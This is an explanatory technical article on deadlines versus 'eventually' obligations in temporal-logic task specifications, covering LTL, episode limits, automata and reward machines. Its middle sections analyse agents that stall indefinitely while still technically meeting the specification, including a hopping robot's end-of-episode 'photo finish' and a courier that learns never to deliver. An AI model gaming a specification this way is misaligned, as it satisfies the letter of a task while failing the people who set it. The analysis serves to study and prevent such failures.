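# Deadlines and minimum counts in task specifications for AI agents

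## Task specifications over time and the meaning of "eventually"

A task specification is a statement of what an agent has to do, precise enough that a person or program can check a record of the agent's behaviour against it. Many specifications concern time. The loosest of these require only that something happen eventually, while stricter ones add a deadline ("within an hour") or a minimum count ("at least ten parcels"). The choice matters most for agents that learn by trial and error, because they get credit for any behaviour that meets the specification, including behaviour the designer would call stalling.

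Most of the notation in this field comes from linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wanted a notion of correctness for programs such as operating systems, which ideally never halt and so have no final output to check. Pnueli proposed responsiveness, which means that whenever a request arrives, the system eventually grants it. Pnueli set aside the separate, quantitative question of whether the response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds.

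### A courier robot and its traces

Suppose a courier robot works in an office building, and at each time step two statements, called propositions, are either true or false: r, "a request arrives", and d, "the robot makes a delivery". A trace is the sequence of states or events that one run of a system produces. The courier's trace only needs to list which of r and d hold at each step. LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turns a run that stops into an infinite trace by repeating its final state forever.

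LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

- X p ("next") holds at step i if p holds at step i + 1.
- F p ("eventually") holds at step i if p holds at some step j ≥ i.
- G p ("always") holds at step i if p holds at every step j ≥ i.
- p U q ("until") holds at step i if q holds at some step j ≥ i and p holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step, step 0. The formula F d is an eventual obligation, which requires a delivery at some time but sets no deadline. The formula G(r → F d), Pnueli's responsiveness, requires every request to have a delivery at the same step or later. Some very short traces satisfy one formula but not the other.

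| Trace | F d | G(r → F d) |
|---|---|---|
| request, idle step, delivery, then idle forever | true | true |
| delivery, request, then idle forever | true | false |
| idle forever | false | true |

In the second trace, the delivery at step 0 satisfies F d regardless of what happens later, but no delivery follows the request at step 1. The third trace satisfies G(r → F d) only because no request ever arrives. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives this as the standard illustration of a formula that holds for reasons unrelated to its purpose. A single delivery also answers every request before it, so a courier with fifty open requests can satisfy the formula by delivering once. This will matter when counts are introduced.

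### Policies, rewards and the probability of satisfying a formula

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. A labelling function assigns to each state the propositions that hold there, so every run of the MDP yields a trace.

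A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, let the policy depend on the whole history, because the best policy for an LTL formula generally needs memory. For example, a courier has to remember an open request if nothing in its surroundings shows that the request is still open.

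In reinforcement learning the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, at each step. It learns a policy with a high expected return, where the return from step t is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

(This G_t is unrelated to the operator G.) The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a hundred steps of delay shrink a reward to about 37% of its value. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that γ can be read as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ.

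An LTL objective replaces the return with the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run under a given policy meets the specification. A policy that always delivers at step 3 and one that always delivers at step 3,000,000 both satisfy F d with probability 1, so the formula gives an agent no reason to prefer the first. Whether the agent has any reason to prefer the second is a separate question.

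### Why no amount of waiting violates "eventually"

If a robot violates the requirement "The robot never enters the server room", it does so at a specific step, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. Alpern and Schneider call a requirement a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it has a finite opening stretch, or prefix, that no continuation can repair. They call a requirement a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it.

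Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Stay out of the server room until you deliver" means that the agent must not enter before the delivery (safety) and that the delivery must eventually happen (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

F d is a liveness property, and the proof is short.

1. Let the courier wait for n steps without a delivery, where n is any number.
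2. Continue the trace with one step at which d holds, followed by anything at all.
3. The continued trace contains a delivery, so it satisfies F d.
4. The n steps of waiting therefore have a continuation that satisfies the formula, which means they have not violated it.

This argument holds for any n. It also works for G(r → F d) if no request arrives after the added delivery, because that delivery then fulfills every request made before it.

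The request formula is harder to check than F d. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study a version of LTL with three verdicts on a finite prefix: true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and unknown otherwise. F d is unknown until the first delivery and true from then on. G(r → F d) is unknown after every finite prefix, because the courier may still answer every outstanding request or may leave a future one unanswered forever. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no run-time monitor, a program that watches a system for violations as it runs, will be useful for a formula of this shape.

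The argument covers every continuation that can be written down, including ones the robot can no longer carry out. If the courier has fallen down a lift shaft and nobody can retrieve it, its trace still doesn't violate F d, although the probability of satisfying F d from there on is zero. Lamport makes the same distinction in *Session 9 Liveness*, a tutorial on specifying algorithms. Someone who knows which algorithm produced an execution may be able to infer that it will never reach some state, but nobody can infer this just by watching the execution. So an engineer who reads the courier's program might well establish that it will never deliver, but couldn't establish this from the log alone.

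### Three couriers at step 1,000

Suppose a log of a robot's first 1,000 steps shows delivery requests at steps 0, 10, 50 and 200. The robot fulfilled the first request after 1 step, the second after 10 and the third after 100. The fourth is still open after 800 steps. At least three quite different robots could have produced this log.

One of them is merely late. It delivers at step 1,200 and never again lets a request wait more than 1,000 steps. It satisfies G(r → F d) and would also have met a deadline of 1,000 steps per request.

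Another robot also delivers at step 1,200, but it leaves the next request open for 10,000 steps, the one after that for 100,000, and each later one ten times as long as the one before. It eventually delivers on every request, so it also satisfies the formula, but no single number k is an upper bound on all its waits.

Of the three robots, only the one that never delivers again violates the formula, because no delivery follows the fourth request. Nobody can distinguish it from a robot that is merely late by reading its log, however long the log gets.

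People who write "eventually" presumably also want to rule out the ever-slower courier. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, observe that designers tend to read F as an abstraction of a deadline whose length they don't know. LTL doesn't support that reading, because F sets no bound on the wait in advance.

One response is to drop liveness properties altogether, since knowing that a program eventually terminates is of little use if it might run for a billion years. Lamport grants part of this objection, noting that termination "within a billion years" is a safety property because any violation shows up in the first billion years of a run. But Lamport keeps liveness as a useful compromise, partly because a failure is informative. An algorithm that never terminates won't terminate within a billion years either. Likewise, a proof that the courier violates G(r → F d)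 shows that it can miss any deadline, however long, while a proof that it satisfies the formula doesn't show that anyone will get a parcel this week.

### The end of an episode as an unstated deadline

Nobody can train an agent on infinite traces, so training usually proceeds in episodes: the agent starts, acts for at most H steps, and then the environment resets. Some tasks, such as running a maze, divide naturally into episodes. Others, such as process control or a courier's working life, go on indefinitely. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) call these continuing tasks in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. Developers still impose time limits on continuing tasks for practical reasons, such as batching and more varied experience, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which covers a widely used library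 of training environments.

"Eventually" has a different meaning when the trace has a last step, which is why Bacchiani works with a finite-trace version of LTL. In that version, F d at step i requires a delivery at some step from i to H. Waiting can therefore violate the formula, and the violation shows at step H. The formula sets a deadline without containing a number, and the time allowed depends on when the request arrives. With H = 200, a request at step 0 allows 200 steps for delivery, a request at step 190 allows ten, and a request at step 200 requires delivery in that same step.

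Evaluation creates a similar pressure toward speed. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) and the benchmark suite *Jaxolotl* (2026) both score never-ending tasks by translating the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace. They then count how many accepting cycles the agent completes in an episode of fixed length (1,000 steps in the former). A cycle is roughly one round of the agent's duties. The formula requires infinitely many rounds at any speed, but faster agents score higher. A courier that completes eight rounds in 1,000 steps beats one that completes four, even if both would carry on forever.

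The effect of then deploying the agent without a time limit depends on what it learned to respond to. Suppose a courier sees a countdown and has learned to deliver when it reaches 5. The courier satisfies F d in every training episode, but if the countdown never reaches 5 in deployment, it never delivers, and its satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0. Suppose another courier has no clock and delivers at each step with probability 0.01. It succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, about 0.87, in a 200-step episode, and with probability 1 without a limit. Deployment looks like an improvement here, but the objective favoured a higher per-step probability only because of the limit. Without a limit, per-step probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 give the same satisfaction probability.

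Something close to the first case has occurred in simulation. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a one-legged hopping robot to travel forward in 300-step episodes, with the remaining time as part of its input. The robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end of the episode, in what they call a "photo finish", and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

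For tasks without a natural end, they propose changing how the learning algorithm treats the cut-off. Many algorithms keep an estimate v(s) of the future return from each state s and adjust it after every step towards a target. If the episode really ends after a step with reward r, for example because the robot has fallen, the target is r alone. If only the time limit has stopped the episode, the target is r + γv(s′), where s′ is the state the robot had reached, so the estimate still includes the rewards that would have followed. With this change, a hopper trained only on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Current software supports the distinction. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* separates "termination", which includes reaching a time limit that belongs to the task, from "truncation" by a limit imposed from outside.

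So an episode limit works as a deadline only to the extent that the training signal makes it one. The same choice arises with language-model agents. *ScienceIDE* (2026) turns scientific codebases into training environments and gives an agent at most 50 turns per task. When a run hits that limit, its reward still counts towards the average used to judge the other runs, but the run's own text is left out of the update. The agent therefore gets no direct penalty for the steps that used up its turns. It probably still has some incentive to finish, because only runs that end within the limit contribute their text to the update.

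Kazemi and colleagues go further and remove the resets, because they argue that episodic training fits badly with specifications about infinite traces. Their agent learns over one uninterrupted lifetime and maximises average reward per step. The guarantee covers only "absolute liveness" properties, which stay satisfied when any finite stretch of behaviour is added before a trace that satisfies them. F d is such a property, but G(r → F d) is not, because an idle trace with no requests satisfies it until an unanswered request is added at the start. The method can handle the weaker requirement F G(r → F d), under which the courier must answer every request from some point on. A courier meets this requirement even if it ignores its first request and then idles forever, as long as no further requests arrive.

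## Why an agent may put off an "eventually" obligation without end

F d permits any finite delay, but a courier will delay without end only if something favours waiting at every step. The agent might gain something while it waits, give too much weight to the immediate drawbacks of acting, or count on its later self to do the job. When several agents share a task, each may also hold back in the hope that the others will do it. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, by Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, analyses this last motive.

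### Ties between delivering now and delivering later

Suppose a courier's only objective is to maximize the probability of satisfying F d, and it can always deliver if it tries. It scores each action by the highest satisfaction probability still achievable after it. Delivering now scores 1. Waiting also scores 1, because the courier can deliver at the next step, where both actions again score 1. If the courier always breaks the tie by waiting, every action it takes has the top score, but it never delivers, so its satisfaction probability is 0.

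Indifference between acting and waiting leads to endless delay only if the tie-breaking rule keeps choosing to wait. A courier that tosses a fair coin at each tie waits one step on average and delivers with probability 1. But a program that takes the first of several equally good actions in a list breaks every tie the same way, so the order of the list could determine whether the parcel is ever delivered.

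### Income from waiting

A small reward for waiting removes the tie. Suppose a delivery gives the courier robot a net reward of 0.8, and each step of waiting before the delivery gives it 0.01, perhaps because it saves battery charge. Suppose also that the designer ranks policies by satisfaction probability first and uses reward only to choose among policies with the same probability. This looks safe, since no amount of reward can make up for a lost delivery.

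A courier that waits n steps and then delivers satisfies F d with probability 1 and collects 0.8 + 0.01n in total. Waiting 1,000 steps yields 10.80 and waiting 1,001 steps yields 10.81, so a longer delay always yields more. A courier that never delivers satisfies F d with probability 0, which ranks it below every policy that delivers. There is therefore no best policy. An algorithm that kept improving the courier's policy would keep lengthening the delay, and as the delay grows without limit, these policies approach the one that never delivers.

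Random delays don't help much. Suppose the courier draws its delay from 2, 4, 8, 16, … steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. It delivers with probability 1, and its expected income is infinite because each possible delay adds 0.01 to that expectation. No policy has a higher expected income, but a courier that makes the same draw and then waits one more step earns more on every draw.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which an agent that naively maximises expected value can get caught in a series of states that it values more than anything it can obtain in finite time.

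If the courier must deliver infinitely often, a best policy can exist in which the gaps between deliveries keep growing. Suppose the courier earns 0.01 in each waiting step and nothing in a delivery step, and maximises its long-run average income. Delivering every tenth step gives an average of 0.009, and delivering every thousandth step gives 0.00999. If each gap is ten times as long as the last, the average approaches the maximum of 0.01, and the courier still makes infinitely many deliveries. The courier therefore has an incentive to deliver ever more slowly, as it did in the earlier example.

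The same behaviour occurs in mean-payoff parity games, in which a player on a graph must meet a requirement, such as visiting a certain state infinitely often, and also wants a high long-run average payoff. In an example in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011), the player gets the best possible value by delaying the required visit longer and longer. This takes infinite memory because the player has to keep track of ever longer gaps. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) uses a similar strategy in a proof, in which the player repeats a profitable cycle more times before each return to the required states and so earns that cycle's full average payoff.

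### The same courier with discounting

Now drop the ranking and let the courier maximise its discounted return, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does. If it waits n steps and then delivers, the return is

V(n) = 0.01(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + 0.8γⁿ = W + (0.8 − W)γⁿ, where W = 0.01/(1 − γ).

W is the value of waiting forever. If W is above 0.8, each extra step of delay raises the return, so the best policy is never to deliver. If W is below 0.8, each extra step lowers the return, so the courier should deliver at once.

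| Steps of waiting before delivery | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9875 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.559 | 0.800 | 0.819 |
| 100 | 0.204 | 0.800 | 0.927 |
| never delivers | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1.000 |

Each step of delay earns the courier 0.01 but reduces the delivery's value by (1 − γ) × 0.8. That loss is 0.008 at γ = 0.99, so the courier does better by waiting, and 0.04 at γ = 0.95, so it does better by delivering immediately. At γ = 0.9875 the loss is exactly 0.01, and all delays are equally good. No value of γ makes a moderate delay the courier's uniquely best policy.

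Discount factors of 0.99 and above are common, so the bad case isn't unusual. A designer could make the delivery worth more. At γ = 0.99 anything above 1 is enough, but at γ = 0.999 the delivery has to be worth more than 10. Going back to ranking satisfaction first doesn't solve the problem either. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 500 steps gives 0.9987 and a delay of 501 steps gives slightly more. Only a courier that never delivers reaches the maximum of 1, so there is again no best policy.

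### Present bias and the unwashed car

An agent with a fixed γ doesn't change its mind just because time passes. If its best plan at step 0 is to deliver at step 50, that is still its best plan at step 49. People often do change their minds this way, and *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) studies a model in which this is enough to cause procrastination. In the model, which comes from Kleinberg and Oren, an agent counts present costs in full and multiplies all later costs and rewards by the same bias factor β, between 0 and 1, whether they fall tomorrow or in ten days.

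In one example, Alice's family promises her 1 euro for washing the car. The car gets dirtier each day, so washing it on day i costs her i/50, while waiting costs nothing. Her β is 1/3 and the reward always lies in the future, so she perceives it as about 0.333 euros.

| Day | Cost of washing today | Perceived cost of washing tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 0.320 | 0.113 |
| 17 | 0.340 | 0.120 |
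| 49 | 0.980 | 0.333 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.340 |

On every day i from 1 onwards, Alice thinks washing the car tomorrow will cost less than washing it today, because (i + 1)/150 is less than i/50. Through day 49 she also thinks the job is worth doing, since the perceived cost of doing it tomorrow is no more than the perceived reward, so each day she plans to wash the car the next day. On day 50 the perceived cost of washing it tomorrow, 0.34, exceeds the perceived reward, 0.333, and she gives up, although on day 1 she could have earned her euro for 2 cents' worth of effort.

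Now suppose the family won't accept the job after day 16. Alice still postpones for fifteen days, but on day 16 she can't postpone any more, and she washes the car because the perceived reward of 0.333 exceeds the cost of 0.32. A deadline one day later would fail, because the cost on day 17 is 0.34. Any earlier deadline would also work, at a lower cost to her.

A larger reward is a poor substitute for the deadline. If the family will accept a wash on any day up to day m, with m above 50, Albers and Kraft show that it has to offer at least (m/50)/β, because Alice will put the job off until day m whatever the reward. For m = 100 that is 6 euros. With no last day, no finite reward will get her to wash the car. Deadlines aren't always this easy to place. In projects with many possible paths, Albers and Kraft prove that deciding whether removing some options will get the agent to finish for a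 fixed reward is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in general.

The endless delay also depends on the bias being the same every day. Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016) let the bias vary in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*. In one example, a student has homework that takes 1 unit of effort on the first day, and the effort doubles with each day of delay. Each day, with probability 2/3, the student counts the effort of working that day as triple, and otherwise counts it correctly. The student postpones only on the biased days, so if the due date is far off, the student does the work on the third day on average. The expected effort still grows exponentially with the number of days allowed, because each further day of delay is only two thirds as likely as the one before but doubles the effort.

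Alice's procrastination also depends on her expecting to keep to her plan. If she knew on day 1 that waiting meant never washing the car, she would compare 0.02 with 0.333 and wash it that day.

### An agent that trusts its later self

Better foresight doesn't always help. In the procrastination paradox, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2013 technical report of that name, the agent has a proof that its later self will do the job, but the job never gets done. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a version with a button. They were interested in programs that rewrite their own code and so have to judge whether the new version will behave well. The argument has four premises.

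1. **Goal:** the agent wants some version of itself to press a button at some time, and doesn't care when.
2. **Sameness:** if the agent doesn't press now, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.
3. **Rule:** the agent skips pressing if it can prove that a press will come even so. Otherwise it presses.
4. **Trust:** the agent accepts as true whatever its next version can prove.

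Suppose the agent skips this step. Its next version will either press or skip. If it skips, the rule implies that it has a proof that a press will come later, and trust implies that the proof is correct. So a press will come either way. The agent has now proved what the rule requires, so it skips. By sameness, every later version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button.

The trust premise makes the agent's theory inconsistent. Let T be that theory, meaning the axioms from which the agent proves things. The premise gives T, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, if T includes basic arithmetic and proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. T therefore proves every statement, including 0 = 1 and the statement that someone will press the button.

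An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does not have this trust in its successors. It can't prove that putting off the button press is safe, so it presses at once. But it also can't approve an obviously harmless rewrite of its own code, a problem that Fallenstein and Soares call the Löbian obstacle. They want an agent that can trust its successors enough to rewrite itself but doesn't put off pressing the button forever.

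One attempt uses an infinite sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which trusts the next. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found such a sequence that is consistent, meaning that no theory in it proves a contradiction. But Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are unsound, meaning that they prove some false statements. The button shows how a theory can be consistent but unsound. An agent with such a theory proves that it will eventually press the button, but it never does. This produces no contradiction because no number of steps without a press refutes "eventually".

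Fallenstein's note then constructs a different infinite sequence of theories that is sound. Each theory adds to ordinary arithmetic the axiom that the next theory is consistent if the current theory's index n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. A computer can check this condition for any particular n. One theory justifies relying on another's proofs only for statements of the form "for every time t, P(t) holds", where a computer can check P(t) for each t. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". If such a statement is false, it fails at some finite t, much as a violated safety property does.

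"Someone will press the button within k steps" is of this form, because a computer can check k steps, but "Someone will press the button" is not. Adding a deadline therefore lets these agents safely trust their successors about the goal, however many there are.

### The well-foundedness reply

The button argument can also look like a mistake in induction. Each version of the agent relies on the next to press the button, but there is no base case, meaning a version that actually presses it. On this view, the paradox arises only if the chain of successors is not well-founded, which means it can continue forever. With a finite chain, the problem disappears.

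Fallenstein and Soares describe such a chain. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can hand over to a successor with T₆, and so on down to T₀. The agent with T₀ has no successor it can trust, so it presses the button, after a delay of at most seven steps. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because the agent can only ever use the argument to justify seven rewrites.

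The reply is correct, but it introduces a deadline, because the number of handovers left is a countdown. The designer doesn't have to choose the starting number. If the first agent may pick any whole number and count down from there, the press always comes, which satisfies F d, but nobody can say in advance by when, so the countdown guarantees little else.

A robot controller can use the same idea without any proofs about itself. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (2012) describes a controller that collects rewards while carrying out an LTL task. Each state has an "energy", which is finite only if the robot can still complete the task from there, and every state with positive finite energy has a move to a state with strictly lower energy. The number of energy levels is finite, so a controller that must keep lowering the energy can't collect rewards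 forever before making progress.

A similar paradox arises outside formal proof. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, Halpern and Moses (2018) describe one in communication protocols, where the agent acts on knowledge, which can't be false. A sender wants a receiver to get one bit, over a network that delivers every message after exactly five rounds. Its program is to skip if it knows that the bit will eventually arrive, and to send the bit otherwise. No behaviour fits this program. If the sender is about to send the bit, it knows the bit will arrive, so it should skip. If it never sends the bit, the bit will never arrive, so it should send it.

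Their repair changes the test so that the sender skips a round only if it believes the bit would arrive even if it sent nothing now. With this test, it sends exactly one message. That result depends on what the sender assumes would happen after a skipped round. If it assumes it would send in the next round, skipping looks safe again.

Replacing proof with probability may not help either. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic logic designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The more recent *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

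### When discounting and exploration protect a learner

A fair objection is that ordinary reinforcement learners don't prove theorems about their successors. They discount the future, and they explore by sometimes trying actions at random.

Discounting blocks a numerical version of the trust problem. Suppose a courier earns nothing by waiting, a delivery is worth 0.8, and the courier starts with a mistaken estimate that the waiting state is worth 5. After each step of waiting, the learning algorithm moves the estimate towards γ times the estimate for the next state, which is the same waiting state. With γ = 1 the target is 5 again, so the estimate never changes and the courier waits forever. With γ = 0.99 each full update reduces the estimate by 1%, and after about 180 updates waiting looks worse than delivering. Discounting also helps agents that use proofs. Fallenstein and Soares show that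 a comparison of discounted sums can take the "for every time t" form, because the total reward after a late enough date can be very small.

This protection fails if the income from one step of waiting exceeds what the delivery loses in that step, as the courier with γ = 0.99 showed, or if the delivery's value grows faster than the discount shrinks it. At γ = 0.99, a delivery whose value grows by 0.5% per step is best made at once, while one whose value grows by 2% per step is always worth putting off. *Achilles Heels* has a harsher example, a game in which the player starts with 2 dollars and may quit or flip a coin at each turn. Heads multiplies the winnings by more than two, while tails loses them all and adds a penalty. If heads triples the winnings, one more flip always has a higher expected value than quitting, even with mild discounting, so a player who follows expected value flips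 until tails comes up.

Some designers of LTL learners deliberately remove the incentive to act early. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) explains why with a choice between two actions. Action A always leads to an accepting state, roughly one that marks progress on the task, every second step. Action B has probability α of leading to one at every step, and otherwise leads to a dead end. With γ close to 1, B has the higher discounted return whenever α is above 1/2, even though A satisfies the formula with probability 1. Eventual discounting avoids this by applying γ once per visit to an accepting state and not for the steps in between. *DeepLTL* (2024) recommends the technique for the same reason.

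For the courier with the single obligation F d, eventual discounting gives the same return for a delivery at step 3 as for one at step 3,000,000. This brings back the tie without creating a preference for delay, so the delivery time once again depends on how the agent breaks ties. Another option is to build discounting into the logic's operators, as in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023).

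Exploration mainly helps when an agent doesn't know what fulfilling the obligation is worth. A courier that has never made a delivery can't know that a delivery is worth 0.8, but it can learn this by attempting deliveries at random. If waiting really is worth more, these attempts won't make the courier prefer to deliver.

Random actions can hide a problem during training. Suppose a courier trained only on satisfaction probability acts at random in one step out of fifty, and half of those random actions are deliveries. If it otherwise waits, it delivers by accident with probability 0.01 per step, so it eventually delivers with probability 1, after about a hundred steps on average. Waiting therefore gets a perfect score, and the courier never needs to learn to deliver on purpose. If the developer turns off the random actions for deployment, the courier may never deliver anything.

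## Deadlines: requiring a response within k steps

An agent with the objective F d can always wait one more step, because the objective has no deadline. The bounded obligation F≤k d adds one by requiring a delivery within k steps. In general, F≤k p holds at step i if p holds at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ i + k. The current step counts, so a courier with the obligation F≤3 d at step 0 can deliver at step 0, 1, 2 or 3.

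When time comes in steps, F≤k is only shorthand, because nested "next" operators express the same requirement. With ∨ for "or",

F≤3 d = d ∨ X(d ∨ X(d ∨ X d)).

The courier must deliver now or satisfy F≤2 d at the next step, and so on down to F≤0 d, which is just d. Each additional step adds a nested X ("next") operator, so a deadline of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 of them. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, "a holds for 100 steps", which in plain LTL becomes a conjunction of 100 terms, the last with 99 X operators in a row.

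The interval form F[a,b] p also sets an earliest time. It holds at step i if p holds at some step from i + a to i + b, so F≤k is the same as F[0,k]. A designer might write F[5,10] d if the recipient is in a meeting for the next five steps. A courier that delivers at step 3 and again at step 7 still satisfies F[5,10] d, so a designer who wants to forbid early deliveries has to add a separate requirement.

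Adding a deadline to Pnueli's responsiveness gives bounded response, G(r → F≤k d). Each request r starts its own period of k steps, within which a delivery d must occur.

### Real time and measured values

A step can stand for a millisecond or an hour. Metric temporal logic (MTL) uses real time instead. It gives every event a time stamp and lets a designer attach a time interval to each operator, so F[0,3] d can mean "d happens within three seconds". No fixed number of nested "next" operators can express this, because any number of events can occur within three seconds.

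MTL also accepts intervals that consist of a single instant, as in "exactly 5 seconds after each request". Alur, Feder and Henzinger point out in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* that if time is continuous and formulas may contain such intervals, no algorithm can tell for every formula whether any trace satisfies it. One way to avoid this problem is to record time with a digital clock that ticks once a second, but then "exactly 5 ticks" covers any gap from just over 4 to just under 6 seconds. Alur and colleagues prefer to ban single-instant intervals, which gives metric interval temporal logic (MITL). A designer can still ask for a delivery between 4.9 and 5.1 seconds after the request.

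With that restriction an algorithm exists, although it may need memory exponential in the size of the formula. Polynomial memory is enough if every interval either starts at 0 or has no upper end. Plain deadlines start at 0, so they are among the timing requirements that take less memory to reason about.

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with inequalities about measured values, such as "the robot is less than 2 metres from the desk". These inequalities give each trace a robustness score, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and grows with the margin. This margin is usually in the measured values, but temporal robustness uses a margin in time.

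| Logic | Time | Basic statements | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL with F≤k | steps | true or false | whole numbers of steps |
| MTL | real numbers | true or false | any interval, even a single instant |
| MITL | real numbers | true or false | any interval longer than an instant |
| STL | real numbers | inequalities about measured values | intervals |

### A countdown automaton for the courier

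For k = 3, a five-state automaton can check G(r → F≤3 d) as the trace unfolds. It starts in the "idle" state, where no request is open. Three other states record how many steps remain for the oldest open request, and the last records that the courier has missed a deadline.

| Current state | Delivery at this step | Request but no delivery | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | 3 left | idle |
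| 3 left | idle | 2 left | 2 left |
| 2 left | idle | 1 left | 1 left |
| 1 left | idle | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

Suppose requests arrive at steps 0 and 2, and the courier delivers at step 3. The automaton moves to "3 left" after step 0, "2 left" after step 1 and "1 left" after step 2. The second request doesn't change the countdown. The delivery at step 3 returns the automaton to "idle" and meets both deadlines, since the second request had until step 5.

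The automaton only has to track the oldest open request. The next delivery answers all open requests together, and newer requests have later deadlines, so a delivery that meets the earliest deadline meets the others too. A request that arrives after the delivery starts a new countdown from the idle state. The automaton therefore needs k countdown states plus "idle" and "violated", for a total of k + 2.

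### When one countdown is not enough

This shortcut fails when the interval's lower end is above zero. Under G(r → F[2,3] d), with requests again at steps 0 and 2, the first request requires a delivery at step 2 or 3, and the second requires one at step 4 or 5. A delivery at step 3 is in time for the first request but too early for the second, so an automaton that returned to "idle" at step 3 would stop tracking the second request while it was still open.

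A simple fix is to record, for each of the last three steps, whether a request made at that step is still open. This takes up to nine states instead of five, one for each of the eight combinations and one for a violation. One delivery can still answer several requests if their intervals overlap. A delivery at step 3 would also have answered a request made at step 1.

Srivathsan and Vishwanath (2026), in *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, give a procedure for real-time requirements that stores each open obligation with a guess at when the awaited event will come, and merges obligations that a single event can fulfil. For an interval from l to u, it needs to store at most 2 + 2⌈l/(u − l)⌉ obligations at once, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An interval from 10 to 20 seconds needs at most 4, one from 10 to 12 needs at most 12, and one from 10 to 11 needs at most 22. The bound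 grows without limit as the interval shrinks towards a single instant, which MITL excludes.

Srivathsan and Vishwanath also point out a problem with tracking requests when the interval has no upper end, such as "at least 5 seconds from now". A delivery late enough for the newest request is late enough for all the older ones, but a procedure that stores only the newest may accept a trace in which requests keep arriving and nothing is ever delivered, because each new request replaces the stored one. They avoid this by also storing one old request until a delivery answers it.

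The single countdown also works only if one delivery answers every open request. That suits a courier that empties a shared out-tray, but not one whose requests each concern a different parcel. G(r → F≤k d) doesn't distinguish between parcels, so the designer would need separate propositions for each of them. Suppose at most one request arrives per step and each delivery answers only the oldest open request. The automaton then has to record which of the last k steps brought a request that is still open, which takes 2ᵏ + 1 states. That is 9 states for k = 3 and over a billion for k = 30, compared with 32 for the single countdown at k = 30.

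### The countdown as part of the agent's state

A courier three steps from the desk can still meet the deadline with three steps left but not with two, and a policy that depends only on the courier's position can't take this into account. The standard solution is to add the automaton's state to the agent's own. At each step the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, the labelling function determines whether r or d holds there, and the automaton updates its state. The agent then chooses its next action based on the pair of position and countdown. With 100 positions and k = 3 there are 500 such pairs, and with k = 30 there are 3,200.

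A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. For the single obligation F≤10 d, it can give a reward of 1 for the first delivery if it happens by step 10, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return then equals the satisfaction probability. For bounded response, it can give a reward of −1 on entering "violated", which makes the expected return equal to minus the probability of a violation. Discounting distorts this, because at γ = 0.99 a violation at step 1,000 lowers the return from step 0 by only about 0.00004.

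*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea to timed reward machines, which have clocks that transitions can test and reset. The agent chooses how long to wait before each action, and the machine can reward or penalise waiting as well as events. In the paper's taxi example, the taxi gets more reward if it waits before each move, which represents driving slowly in heavy traffic, but it has to pick up its passenger by time 14.

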